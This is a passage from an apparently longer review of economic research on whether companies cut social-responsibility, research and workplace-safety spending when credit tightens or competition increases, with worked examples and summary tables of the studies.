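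The estimated effect on responsibility is tiny but imprecise. With the usual margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.14 points to a rise of 0.11. The unlucky companies averaged 1.7 strengths before the crisis, so a fall of up to 8 percent remains possible. Flammer and Ioannou also used another rating provider's scores, which run from 0 to 100. The environmental score fell by 0.7 points, the social score by 1.0 and the governance score by 1.8. None of these falls differs reliably from zero, but only 181 companies had such scores, so modest cuts could easily have gone undetected.

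KLD strengths barely changed even among companies with above-average amounts to refinance for their size, which should have found it harder to protect their programmes. At these companies, staff fell by 3.6 percent and capital spending by 3.1 percent of the value of property, plant and equipment. The pattern was the same in industries where sales had collapsed. Companies with large cash reserves cut nothing. Those without them cut staff and capital spending but kept their responsibility scores, which is harder to explain with the slack view.

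Flammer and Ioannou describe this as companies substituting research and social responsibility for labour and equipment. They point out that KLD strengths rose relative to the number of employees and to capital spending. But those ratios would have risen even if KLD strengths had stayed the same, because staff numbers and capital spending fell.

### Returns and the cost of capital

Their explanation starts from the ordinary rule that a company should fund a project if its return is higher than the cost of capital, the average rate the company must pay lenders and shareholders for its money. The company in the following example is invented.

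| Project | Annual return | Decision when capital costs 8% | Decision when capital costs 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product research | 20% | Fund | Fund |
| Childcare and training for staff | 18% | Fund | Fund |
| Extra production line | 12% | Fund | Cancel |
| Sponsorship of a local festival | 10% | Fund | Cancel |

When the cost of capital rises from 8 to 14 percent, the company keeps the staff programme because its 18 percent return is still higher. It drops the sponsorship, which was profitable at 8 percent but loses money at 14. The managers can make this choice without valuing one good cause above the other.

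The cost of capital rose by less than in this example, because the cost of debt rose by four points and debt is only part of a company's capital. With a smaller increase, fewer projects would return less than the cost of capital, which may be one reason companies kept so much of their responsibility spending.

If companies protect responsibility spending because it pays, they should cut it where it pays least. A childcare scheme or a cleaner factory may attract shoppers to a consumer brand but do little for a maker of industrial valves, whose customers buy through formal procedures focused on cost and value. Flammer and Ioannou therefore separated companies that sell to other businesses from the rest. Expensive credit lowered the number of strengths by about 0.12 among the business suppliers and raised it by about 0.04 among the others. The difference is statistically significant, though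 Flammer and Ioannou don't report a separate test of whether the fall among business suppliers differs from zero. Research spending followed the same pattern, with cuts in the industries that depend on it least.

The argument has a problem. A company that follows the rule will already have funded every responsibility project that returns more than 8 percent, including some that return 9 or 10. When capital becomes more expensive, it should cancel the projects that return 9 or 10 percent, even if the programme as a whole is very profitable. If the company's ratings don't change at all, either it had no such projects or the ratings did not reflect their loss. The second explanation seems quite likely, given how coarse the ratings are.

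Flammer and Ioannou considered two other explanations. One is that companies put off decisions when the future is uncertain, but see less reason to postpone responsibility projects than factories. If so, companies with more volatile share prices should have behaved differently, and they didn't. The other is that programmes are hard to stop. They could test this in some detail for research spending, and the importance of research to the industry still mattered after they allowed for the length of product cycles and for how much each company's research budget usually varied. For responsibility spending they could only compare business suppliers with other companies, so inertia may still be part of the explanation.

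They also found that in 2010 and 2011, companies that had cut staff and capital spending but kept up research and responsibility spending earned 2.8 percentage points more on their assets than companies that had cut all four. This is a large difference, since the average return before the crisis was 13 percent. Companies that had cut nothing earned 1.6 points more than those that had cut all four, and companies that had protected only staff and capital spending earned 0.4 points more, but neither difference is reliable. Stock analysts were also less likely to recommend selling the shares of companies that had protected research and responsibility spending.

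Flammer and Ioannou warn against treating this as cause and effect. Although it was chance that some companies had to refinance at a bad moment, their managers chose what to cut, and those at companies with better prospects may have felt able to keep more. The comparison covers only 204 companies and doesn't separate responsibility spending from research spending, so the research alone might account for the later profits.

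### Strategic and tactical programmes

Bansal, Jiang and Jung (2015), in *Managing Responsibly in Tough Economic Times*, classed responsibility programmes as strategic or tactical, depending on how deeply companies had built them into the business. Strategic programmes are long-term, require large resources and change how the company is organised, while tactical ones are short-term, cost relatively little and leave the organisation unchanged. *The Subtleties of CSR in Hard Times*, in strategy+business, cites a one-time donation to hunger relief as a typical tactical activity. Reworking a supply chain to reduce environmental damage would be strategic.

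Bansal and colleagues studied 1,666 American companies from 2003 to 2009 and found that they cut back on both strategic and tactical responsibility programmes in the recession, though strategic programmes lasted better. Strong financial performance offset some of the damage, more so for strategic programmes, and some of the strongest companies even expanded their strategic programmes. Money therefore mattered even for the best-protected programmes, which is consistent with the slack view.

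The chip maker Intel, for example, made new commitments. According to strategy+business, its net income fell 90 percent and its share price fell 42 percent in 2008, yet it pledged $100 million to education programmes around the world and bought certificates for 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours of renewable energy. The example is less decisive than it looks, because a company can have a terrible year and still have plenty of cash.

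Reports from inside companies broadly agree that charity was among the first things cut. In the summer of 2009 Barnor interviewed managers at nine British companies with good responsibility records and surveyed 24 organisations. Where the nine had made cuts, they had cut charity, community work and environmental projects that needed a lot of cash at the start. Many of the teams that ran the programmes had escaped job losses. This is a small group of companies that had done well in a responsibility index, and the respondents had an interest in the subject. But *Sustainability in constrained economic times* (2020) similarly reports that US companies cut philanthropy after the recession and left other sustainability programmes alone.

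These accounts don't fit easily with the idea of reputational insurance. Godfrey and colleagues found that good works for society at large protect a company, and charity belongs in that category. If companies kept their programmes mainly for the insurance, they should have protected their charitable giving. A single donation may earn very little goodwill, as Shiu and Yang's results would suggest, so a company loses little by skipping it. It would lose more by dropping a ten-year commitment to a town's schools. Managers also may not think much about insurance when they need to find savings by the end of the quarter.

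Bansal and colleagues explain the survival of strategic programmes differently from Flammer and Ioannou. Companies have often turned these programmes into routines, so ending them means changing how people work. Even a routine that earns nothing can survive a short recession, because dismantling it takes effort and managers are busy, but it is less likely to survive a long one. A programme that does earn 18 percent should last as long as it keeps earning that. The recession of 2008–09 was over within two years, so it doesn't show which of these reasons mattered more.

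### Whether the payoff is real

If trust is most valuable in a crisis, responsible companies should do better than others when markets fall. Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2017), in *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance*, found that during the 2008–09 crisis, companies with high responsibility ratings had share returns four to seven percentage points higher than otherwise similar companies with low ratings. The highly rated companies were also more profitable, increased their sales faster, sold more per employee and raised more debt. These results make it less likely that their returns were higher simply because investors preferred responsible companies.

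Lins and colleagues found no difference in returns before or after the crisis. That fits the idea that a good record matters when people have lost trust in business generally. It also means the low-rated companies did not catch up later, which they might have done if investors had only panicked. A later summary of the work, *Social capital, trust, and corporate performance* (Lins, Servaes and Tamayo, 2019), reports an even larger advantage in the crisis that followed the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

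For a company with a market value of $10 billion, four to seven percentage points come to $400–700 million. If such a crisis occurred once every ten years, the gain would justify spending about $40–70 million a year, ignoring interest. But this gain comes from having a good record when the crisis begins, so it doesn't show that a company benefits from continuing to spend once the crisis has started. A manager might cut the programmes in the first month and still benefit from the trust that earlier spending had built, at least until somebody noticed. The company has a financial reason to keep spending during the crisis only if staff, customers and lenders can see the cuts, or if it expects to need their trust again fairly soon.

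DesJardine, Bansal and Yang studied the resilience of 963 American companies in the financial crisis, measured by how much each one lost and how long it took to recover. Strategic social and environmental practices contributed more to resilience than tactical ones. If that is right, and companies protect the spending that pays, they would cut tactical programmes first.

The stock-market crash of 2020 was another test, and researchers disagree about the result. Albuquerque, Koskinen and colleagues found in *Resiliency of Environmental and Social Stocks* (2020) that companies with high environmental and social ratings had higher returns, steadier share prices and better operating margins in the first quarter of that year. Returns were higher still for responsible companies that advertised heavily, which suggests that loyal customers were part of the reason. One of these researchers wrote in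 ECO News' *The Resiliency of Environmental and Social Stocks during the COVID-19 Market Crash* that loyal customers mattered much more than responsible investors. But Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues studied the same crash and found no evidence that responsibility ratings affected returns.

The two crashes had different causes, which may explain part of the disagreement. In 2008 people had good reason to doubt the honesty of banks and other companies. In 2020 a virus and lockdowns stopped business, and a reputation for honesty was less obviously useful to a company whose shops had to close. If responsibility spending pays by building trust, the benefit should have been smaller in 2020, and a study can easily detect a small benefit with one set of ratings and controls and miss it with another. The evidence for a payoff is therefore stronger for crises of trust than for downturns in general. Even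 in 2008–09, companies did not get their ratings by chance, so some unmeasured quality, such as competent management, could have produced both the good ratings and the better returns.

### Two readings of the same ratings

Much of the evidence for both views comes from KLD ratings, so it is odd that the conclusions differ so much.

| Study | Years | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 1991–2008 | Constrained and other companies, inside and outside the share bubble | Constrained companies gained when money was easy |
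| Harrison and Berman | 1995–2009 | Years after slow and fast economic growth | Strengths and concerns both rose after slow growth |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2003–2009 | Recession and earlier years | Both kinds of programme fell, strategic ones less |
| Flammer and Ioannou | 2007–2009 | Debt due just after and just before August 2007 | No difference in strengths |

The sharpest conflict is between Hong and colleagues, who found that responsibility responded more to money than capital spending did, and Flammer and Ioannou, who found the opposite. Their different treatment of KLD's concerns doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Hong and colleagues subtracted concerns from strengths, while Flammer and Ioannou counted only strengths and might have missed companies that let problems build up. But when Flammer and Ioannou repeated their analysis with concerns subtracted, they got nearly the same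 result, a fall of 0.01 points with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. That range excludes even the smaller gains, of about 0.15 points, that Hong and colleagues found in the bubble.

Whether finance became easier or harder to get probably matters more. Hong and colleagues' clearest result concerns companies that suddenly found money easier to raise, while Flammer and Ioannou studied companies that suddenly found it more expensive. Managers may start programmes when they have money and then be slow to end them, because staff and customers expect them or because they have become routine. In that case, easy money would raise the ratings, but a credit shortage would not lower them for some time. Hong and colleagues' estimates for the years after the bubble, when money became scarce again, are too imprecise to rule this out. Attitudes may also have changed between the two periods. Barnor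 describes the recession of 2008–09 as the first global one in which corporate responsibility was part of ordinary business language.

Flammer and Ioannou also looked at only two years, a short time for ratings that change so slowly. Corporate giving fell sharply in 2009, which suggests that the ratings could have missed real cuts. Companies report staff numbers and capital spending in their accounts every year, so the comparison was more likely to detect cuts in those than in responsibility spending.

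The apparent conflict with Bansal and colleagues is easier to explain. They compared the recession with earlier years, so their results include cuts that all companies made alike. Such cuts cancel out in Flammer and Ioannou's comparison. Companies may well have cut their programmes because of the recession without cutting them further because of expensive credit. The increase in strengths that Harrison and Berman found is harder to explain, but it may reflect the long-term rise in ratings.

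Averages also hide differences that matter to anyone who depends on a particular programme. The near-zero effect in Flammer and Ioannou's study combines a fall among companies that sell to other businesses with a slight rise elsewhere. The overall decline that Bansal and colleagues found also includes strong companies that expanded their long-term work. In 2008, a food bank that relied on yearly gifts from a maker of machine parts would have had much more reason to worry than a childcare scheme at a profitable consumer brand.

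A proper test of the two views would need companies that were desperately short of money and had programmes with high returns. The slack view predicts that these companies would cut the programmes anyway, since a company that can't raise cash can't fund everything worth funding, while the strategic view predicts that they would find the money elsewhere. Flammer and Ioannou's companies without large cash reserves come closest, and they did keep their scores. But the unlucky group as a whole still earned $336 million a year on average during the crisis. All of these companies also had large commercial loans, which many small and recently listed companies can't get, and they could still borrow during the crisis, though they paid more for it. The study is therefore better evidence about companies under moderate pressure than about companies that are running out of money.

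## Whether competition cuts responsibility spending or raises it

A company with plenty of cash and easy credit can still come under pressure if a rival starts selling the same goods for less. Its managers may then cut responsibility spending if they think customers won't miss it, or raise it to give customers a new reason to stay. Economists disagree about which response to expect, and both sides can point to companies that behaved as they predict.

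### Undercutting rivals and standing out from them

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. One example is child labour. Children are cheaper to employ than adults, even allowing for how much less they produce, so a shoe factory that hires them can lower its prices. Its competitors must then hire children too or go out of business. In a less extreme case, the competitors survive but earn less. Shleifer assumes that owners want less ethical conduct when their income falls, as they do with other things that cost money, so an owner who dislikes child labour as much as ever may still become less willing to pay to avoid it.

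The argument applies only where bad conduct saves money, which Shleifer illustrates with bribery. An importer who bribes a customs official to charge a lower tariff can pass the saving on to customers, so rivals have to bribe as well. An importer who has to bribe an official for a permit that should be free has higher costs, and rivals don't need to copy that. Dropping a voluntary programme usually saves money and breaks no law, so responsibility spending should be especially vulnerable to competition.

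Shleifer expects appeals to conscience to work mainly on companies with profits to spare. Protesters can persuade Nike not to use child labour because its brand lets it charge more than its costs. A subcontractor without a famous brand can't afford to comply. Public opinion might eventually reward the subcontractor for employing only adults, but most shoppers want cheaper shoes, and the business may fail before they change their minds. Shleifer is more hopeful about the very long run, because competition makes countries richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct.

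The opposing view is that competition raises responsibility spending, because a company that can't win on price needs another way to attract buyers. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, applies this argument to American manufacturers facing cheap imports. These manufacturers struggle to match the prices of factories in low-wage countries, but they have closer ties to American customers, employees and towns. Safer products may keep the customers, and better working conditions may keep the skilled staff. As products and prices become more alike, a good responsibility record becomes one of the few remaining differences between suppliers.

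### A worked example

To compare the two views, suppose a product costs 100 to make and sells for 102. Making it responsibly adds 3 to the cost, and a share s of buyers will pay 5 more for the responsible version. The rest will switch to a rival if the price rises.

If the company goes responsible and keeps only the willing buyers, it charges 107, has costs of 103 and earns 4 on each sale. It used to earn 2 on each sale, but from everybody. The change pays if

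4s > 2, so s must exceed one half.

Now competition cuts the ordinary price to 100.5. The ordinary product earns only 0.5, while the responsible one sells for 105.5 and earns 2.5. The change pays if

2.5s > 0.5, so s must exceed one fifth.

The table gives the company's total profit if there are 100 buyers and each buys one unit.

| | Ordinary price 102 | Ordinary price 100.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product, all 100 buyers | 200 | 50 |
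| Responsible product, 60 willing buyers | 240 | 150 |
| Responsible product, 30 willing buyers | 120 | 75 |
| Responsible product, 10 willing buyers | 40 | 25 |

The company should be responsible at either price if it has 60 willing buyers, and at neither if it has 10. If it has 30, it should be responsible only at the lower price that competition brings, because its ordinary business is then so unprofitable that it loses little by giving up 70 customers. Its profit still falls from 200 to 75.

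If buyers can't see the spending, none of them will pay extra for it, so s is zero and the change is never profitable. An owner with a conscience might still make a small improvement that nobody notices. If it adds 1 to the cost of each unit, the company makes a profit of 1 per unit at a price of 102 but loses 0.5 at a price of 100.5. This is Shleifer's case. The same fall in price can therefore make a company start spending on things its customers value and stop spending on things they can't see.

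The example assumes that the company sells only one version. If it could sell both, it would offer the responsible one to willing buyers at either price, because it would earn 2 more on each of them. This isn't possible with many responsible practices, since a factory can't run its filters only for the customers who care. The example also assumes that willing buyers will pay 5 extra however cheap the ordinary product becomes.

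All the costs in the example rise and fall with sales. If the company also had to spend 40 on new equipment, its profit of 75 would drop to 35, less than the 50 it would earn by carrying on as before. Responsibility that needs large upfront spending is therefore harder to use as an escape from competition.

In the example, rivals do not copy the company. If they did, they might bid the price of the responsible version down from 105.5 to 103.5, where it earns no more per sale than the ordinary one. Willing buyers could still get the responsible version, and would pay only 3 more than for the ordinary one. Such copying could keep responsible production going once it has started, but a company that expects to be copied has less reason to go first.

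Companies seem to follow one another on social responsibility. Hawn and Kang, in *The Market for Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR)*, studied 542 American companies in 40 industries and found that a company did more when its competitors did more. They had considered the opposite possibility, that a company would compete in other ways once responsibility no longer set it apart.

### Evidence that competition raises it

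Simply comparing more and less competitive industries would not show whether competition cuts or raises responsibility spending, because managers who think long-term may prefer less competitive industries, and an established company may use this spending to keep newcomers out. Flammer therefore looked at American import tariffs, which largely change for reasons unrelated to any one company's social record. When a tariff falls, foreign rivals can sell at lower prices, so domestic companies face more competition.

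The study covers 1992 to 2005, although the last large tariff cut in it came in 1998. Flammer counted a cut as large if it was at least three times the industry's average yearly change, which left 34 cuts affecting 254 companies. Flammer paired each company with a similar one in the same broad sector whose tariff had not fallen sharply. The study then compared how the two groups' KLD strengths changed between the three years before the cut and the three years after.

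The affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 strengths relative to the others, a rise of 18 to 23 percent from their earlier average of 1.75. The difference became substantial only after about two years, which is plausible if new programmes take time to set up. Larger tariff cuts had larger effects. The gain was about 0.25 when Flammer counted only cuts at least twice the average, and about 0.5 when the threshold was four times the average.

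Managers apparently noticed the tariff cuts, even though the average tariff fell only from 2.6 to 1.3 percent, which may seem too little to change how a company treats its staff. In a subset of the companies, those affected by a cut became 38 percent more likely to discuss growing competition in their annual reports, compared with 7 percent for the others.

Nearly half of the gain was in the treatment of employees (0.17 strengths) and more than a third was in the treatment of customers (0.13). Environmental strengths rose by 0.06, and strengths that benefit society at large didn't change. One would expect this pattern if companies were competing for buyers and workers, who notice how a company treats them. It also suggests that competition does little for charities that depend on company donations. According to a later review, the management researchers Fisman, Heal and Nair likewise found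 no link between competition and corporate philanthropy.

Companies that sell to the public gained about 0.56 strengths, and those that supply other businesses gained about 0.25. Flammer warns that the difference may have another explanation, since foreign rivals' prices may be especially low in consumer goods. Although business suppliers gained strengths here, Flammer and Ioannou found that such companies lost strengths when credit became expensive. Losing customers to imports and facing higher interest rates apparently lead to different decisions.

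These results share the usual weaknesses of KLD ratings, though Flammer checked that more advertising could not explain the gain. Flammer also counted only companies that stayed in the database for at least a year after the tariff cut, so the study would miss any that imports quickly drove out of business. Those companies may have cut all the spending they could in their last months.

In *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020) followed 1,789 manufacturers in 47 countries from 2002 to 2015 and compared each one's responsibility score with the strictness of its country's competition law. These laws restrict price-fixing, mergers that create monopolies and the abuse of a dominant position. When the law became stricter by one standard deviation, companies' scores rose by about 5 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, or a quarter of a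 standard deviation.

Because Ding and colleagues followed the same companies over time, permanent differences between countries can't explain the result. Countries that tighten their competition laws may be making other reforms too, but the estimate hardly moved when the researchers controlled for financial development, institutional quality and economic freedom. They also found no sign that changes in corporate responsibility led to changes in the law. However, their index of competition laws ends in 2010, and they assumed the laws stayed the same for the next five years.

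The effect of stricter competition law depended heavily on social norms. Ding and colleagues used a survey that asked people in each country whether they put the environment ahead of the economy, wanted more say at work and in their communities, and cared more about a humane society than a stable economy. In countries that scored above the median on these questions, stricter competition law had about twice the average effect. In the others, it had no effect distinguishable from zero. In the worked example, s is probably larger where more people hold these values, so more companies find that responsibility pays.

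The same tightening of the law also raised scores more for companies that had been dominant in their markets, by 9.8 points compared with 4.4 for the rest. This makes sense, because a law against monopoly does little in an industry that is already competitive. Companies short of finance raised their scores less, as the slack view predicts. Both findings suggest that competition encourages responsibility most among companies that can still afford it.

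A study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) looked beyond ratings and found that companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety, had fewer injuries for their size, and tended to link executives' pay to social and environmental goals. The researchers conclude that competition deters misconduct and suggest that governments could promote competition for that reason.

### Evidence that competition cuts it

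China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and had to cut its import tariffs. Duanmu, Bu and Pittman (2018), in *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, used these cuts much as Flammer used the American ones. Industries that had been well protected in 1999 faced the largest increase in foreign competition, so their factories should have changed the most.

The factories were in Jiangsu, a rich province next to Shanghai, where a government programme published a colour rating for each one, from black (worst) to green (best). The ratings drew on evidence such as inspections, pollution accidents and public complaints, so they reflected actual conduct more closely than KLD's strengths do. From 2002 onwards, ratings fell more in the industries that had lost the most protection.

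The main estimate is fragile. It appears only when Duanmu and colleagues allow each city to follow its own trend over time, and even then it is not quite significant at the 5 percent level. They report that one standard deviation more competition lowers the score by 16 percent, or 0.76 points on the five-point scale. That seems far too large. With their coefficient of 0.019, a fall that large would require tariffs to differ by 40 percentage points. The fall is more likely to be about 0.16 points.

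Ratings fell further at factories that competed by keeping their costs low, and less at those that spent heavily on advertising by their industry's standards. Duanmu and colleagues took heavy advertising as a sign that a factory was trying to stand out. The estimated fall was about twice as large when they left out factories with the two worst ratings to focus on conduct beyond basic compliance. However, some of the remaining factories still exceeded their limits on total pollution, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate that conduct.

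Jiangsu's factories had less to gain from a good record than Flammer's American companies did. Duanmu and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese shoppers at the time cared mainly about price and how well a product worked. Chinese manufacturers could also compete on cost, which American ones often could not. The Chinese manufacturers' markets were also much more crowded. On a standard measure of concentration, the large American companies in KLD's database operated in markets that were, on average, about as concentrated as one with seven equal competitors. The equivalent for Chinese manufacturers was about 53 competitors, although the two countries classify industries differently.

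The difference in what buyers wanted may explain that contrast better than the number of rivals does. The contrast could also fit the sociologist John Campbell's expectation that responsibility would be greatest at moderate levels of competition. But when Hawn and Kang looked for this pattern among American companies, they found that responsibility rose steadily with competition.

Hawn and Kang also note that a rise in each company's responsibility needn't mean a rise in the industry's total, which is what matters to people who breathe the air near a group of factories. Using their American data, they simulated each industry moving step by step from monopoly to perfect competition, and the total fell in every sector. The simulation is weaker evidence than a real change in tariffs, because it assumes that companies do good only for profit and relies on data from years when market structure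 hardly changed.

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. Drivers whose cars fail have to pay for repairs, so they want garages to pass cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by being lenient. A loyal customer may bring a garage thousands of dollars in servicing and repairs.

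Bennett and colleagues think it very unlikely that cleaner cars in crowded areas explain the result. Competition increased leniency most for cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate, such as older ones, for which a mechanic could secretly test a cleaner car instead. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. Each additional competitor mattered less than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth.

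New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. They had few regular customers and a high risk of failure, and they couldn't offer a low introductory price. This makes it harder to rely on a few honest incumbents to maintain standards, because a newcomer can win their customers by cheating. The study concerns illegal conduct, though, whereas a company can drop a voluntary programme without risking a fine.

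Competition can also encourage cheating that customers don't know about. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research on how much new cars pollute on the road. Laboratory tests were unreliable because Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that recognised a test and changed how the engine ran. Buyers could compare cars' price and performance, but not their emissions. The researchers found more cheating where competition was fiercer, which they measured by car makers' market shares and the number of similar models available to buyers.

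### What buyers can see and what they want

The evidence conflicts less once one asks what the people a company was competing for could see, and what they wanted.

| Conduct | Who could judge it | What they wanted | Change under stronger competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How American manufacturers treat staff | The staff | Better treatment | Improved |
| Pollution from factories in Jiangsu | Anyone, from published ratings | Mainly low prices | Worsened |
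| Emissions tests in New York | The driver | A pass | More lenient |
| Emissions from new cars | Hardly anyone | Unclear | More cheating |

Making a company's conduct more visible helps only if the people who see it are willing to reward the company for behaving well. The Jiangsu ratings let anyone learn which factories were dirty, but a buyer who cared only about price had no reason to use the information. New York's drivers knew which garages were lenient and chose them for that reason.

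In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) make this idea more precise. They examine a common excuse for selling something harmful, that if one company refuses, "someone else will". For example, if cages are banned, an egg farmer may lose customers to imported eggs from caged birds, without any benefit to the hens. Dewatripont and Tirole show that stronger competition needn't make companies behave any worse, even though customers leave more readily, which might be expected to make the excuse more tempting.

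When competition becomes fiercer, a company may lose more customers by behaving well, but it also earns less from each one, so the total cost may not change. Suppose a company makes a profit of $2 per customer and would lose 5 customers by behaving well. That would cost it $10. If fiercer competition raised the number of lost customers to 10 but cut the profit to $1 per customer, the cost would still be $10.

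In their model, a company chooses how ethically to behave, a, as well as its price. W(a) is the benefit to society from each unit sold, and α is how much the company cares about that benefit. The unit cost is c(a), and φ(a) is how much the conduct costs the buyer, so φ falls as a rises if buyers like ethical conduct. When the company sets its own price, it chooses a so that

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

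where the dashes mark the effect of behaving slightly better. The company goes on improving until the extra benefit, weighted by how much it cares, only just covers the extra cost to itself and its customers. Competition doesn't appear in the equation, so it doesn't affect the choice.

If the price p is fixed, the condition becomes

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a) × η(p − c)/p

where η is the percentage of sales the company would lose if its price to buyers rose by 1 percent. A company free to choose its price would set it so that η(p − c)/p equals 1, which gives the earlier equation. With a fixed price this no longer happens. If profit is a fifth of the price and η rises from 5 to 10, the last term doubles, and so does the weight the company gives to its customers' wishes. Competition then improves conduct if customers want it to be ethical and worsens it if they don't.

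The model fits the New York garages very well. They couldn't compete on price, their customers wanted a pass, and competition made them more lenient. It fits the car makers less well, since they set their own prices and the model predicts that competition makes no difference in that case, possibly because it assumes that the cost of good conduct rises in proportion to sales. Designing a cleaner engine costs about the same whether a company sells ten thousand cars or a million, so a company that loses sales to its rivals has to recover the cost from fewer buyers.

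Another reason the worked example reaches a different result from the model is that buyers in the example differ, and the company has to choose between them. Competition would not have mattered if they were all alike. If every buyer would pay 5 for an improvement that costs 3, the company would make it under any amount of competition, and if every buyer would pay only 2, it would never make it for profit alone. In many real markets, buyers do differ, with some caring about a factory's emissions and others looking only at the price.

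Dewatripont and Tirole's model gives each company a fixed degree of concern, α, but Shleifer expects owners to care less about ethics, relative to money, as their profits fall. If Shleifer is right, thin profits would lower α, and conduct would worsen even where prices are flexible. A 2015 laboratory experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao, which Dewatripont and Tirole cite, gives some support to a fixed α. Sellers could choose between a clean product and a cheaper, polluting one, and more competition did not reduce participants' concern for the people the pollution harmed.

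If customers prefer unethical conduct, a company that cares more about ethics than its rivals has to offset its disadvantage with a lower price, and it can't sell below cost for long. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, very strong competition then pushes every company towards the standard of the least ethical profit-seeking company. They mention a study of American hospitals in which non-profits gave financial results more weight in managers' pay and dismissals when they faced more competition from for-profit hospitals.

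Dewatripont and Tirole therefore think governments should focus more on who owns companies and how they reward managers than on limiting competition. They cite research finding that private-equity buyouts of American nursing homes raised short-term deaths among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, by 10 percent. The acquired homes had fewer nursing staff and met fewer of the required standards. Families choosing a home could probably see its price and furniture more easily than whether it had enough nurses at night.

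## What happens to safety and research spending whose benefits are slow and hard to see

Most companies do some work, such as maintaining machines, training staff and doing basic research, where a cut saves money at once and does its damage later. If a nursing home cuts back on night staff, for example, visitors may notice nothing for months. A company could keep its KLD score through a slump while its machines wore out. Studies that measure injuries, toxic releases and research spending give better evidence of whether companies are making such cuts.

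### What a company saves by neglecting safety

For *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw asked safety specialists what companies spend their safety money on. Some goes to equipment, such as synthetic hoisting cable, which recoils less than steel when it breaks. Much of the rest pays for people's time, including training, safety committees and checks that staff follow the rules. Taking a faulty machine out of use until it is repaired also reduces output. Companies generally don't track these costs. One exception, the drilling contractor Patterson-UTI, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7 percent of its income.

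Suppose a factory can save $1 million by skipping a year's maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 to 5 percent for the next three years. An accident would cost the company $12 million and its injured workers another $8 million in uncompensated losses. The extra risk costs the company about $1.08 million on average, slightly more than the maintenance, so a company with enough cash would do the maintenance. A company so short of cash that it would give up $1.30 later to have $1 today would skip it.

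That company has an 86 percent chance of having no accident in the three years, so its managers will probably conclude that the maintenance was unnecessary. The company leaves the workers' expected loss of $720,000 out of its calculation unless the workers demand higher pay for the risk.

Cohn and Wardlaw expect companies that are short of money to neglect safety for much the same reasons. The returns come slowly, and serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to show investors what the spending achieves. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. Government investigators partly blamed managers who, under pressure to cut costs, had decided not to replace a worn valve.

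### Injuries at companies short of money

Cohn and Wardlaw tested the idea by matching company accounts from 2002 to 2009 with a government survey in which employers report every injury that needs more than first aid. Their data had 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 American companies. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every hundred employees.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt was higher by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries per hour worked the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so the result doesn't simply reflect heavier borrowing in dangerous industries. Debt predicted injuries for at least two years, but injuries did not predict later debt, so accidents probably weren't causing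 the borrowing. However, the cash a company held or earned made no difference in this comparison, and Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat these results as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

They therefore used events that gave companies money, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to safety: the 2004 tax holiday, the 2008 credit shortage and changes in the oil price. For the oil test, they studied workplaces that don't produce oil but belong to companies that do, since a high oil price gives the parent company more money to spend on all its sites.

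| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injury rate | Implied change for one standard deviation of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | Parent company had foreign profits | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Credit shortage | Parent company had debt of at least 3% of its assets due within a year | +2.8% | +11.9% |
| Doubling of the oil price | Parent company also produced oil | −2.2% | −8.4% |

The last column scales the effects up to a large change in cash flow, about 15 percent of a company's assets. The figure for the credit shortage looks too high, because the coefficient Cohn and Wardlaw print for it would scale up to about 9 percent.

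In the credit test, Cohn and Wardlaw found that workers were injured more often at companies with debt falling due. Flammer and Ioannou used a similar shock and found that responsibility scores held steady. Both results would be expected if companies kept the programmes that outsiders could see and cut spending on the rest.

It is also the weakest of their tests, because the affected workplaces were in different industries from the comparison group and their injury rates were already following a different trend before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the analysis with groups matched on one characteristic at a time, including the earlier trend. Injuries rose in every version, and all but one of the estimates were statistically significant.

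The groups in the tax-holiday test had nearly identical trends beforehand, but the oil test covers only 19 parent companies. In both tests, extra money reduced injuries most at companies with heavy debts. Yet Rusinova and Wernicke found that the most financially constrained companies lost KLD strengths after the same tax holiday. The two tax-holiday studies measure constraint differently, but these companies' visible records may have worsened while their factories became safer.

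Neglecting safety appears to be expensive in the long run. A company with an injury rate one standard deviation higher was worth 6.1 percent less the following year, which Cohn and Wardlaw convert to roughly $99,000 per injury. They warn that this estimate rests on many assumptions. Badly managed companies also probably have both more injuries and lower values, so injuries may not explain the whole difference. If the estimate is roughly right, some companies cut safety spending that would have paid for itself. That would count against the strategic view, which predicts that companies protect profitable spending.

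Lenders can add to the pressure. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), workers' safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

### Profit targets and booms

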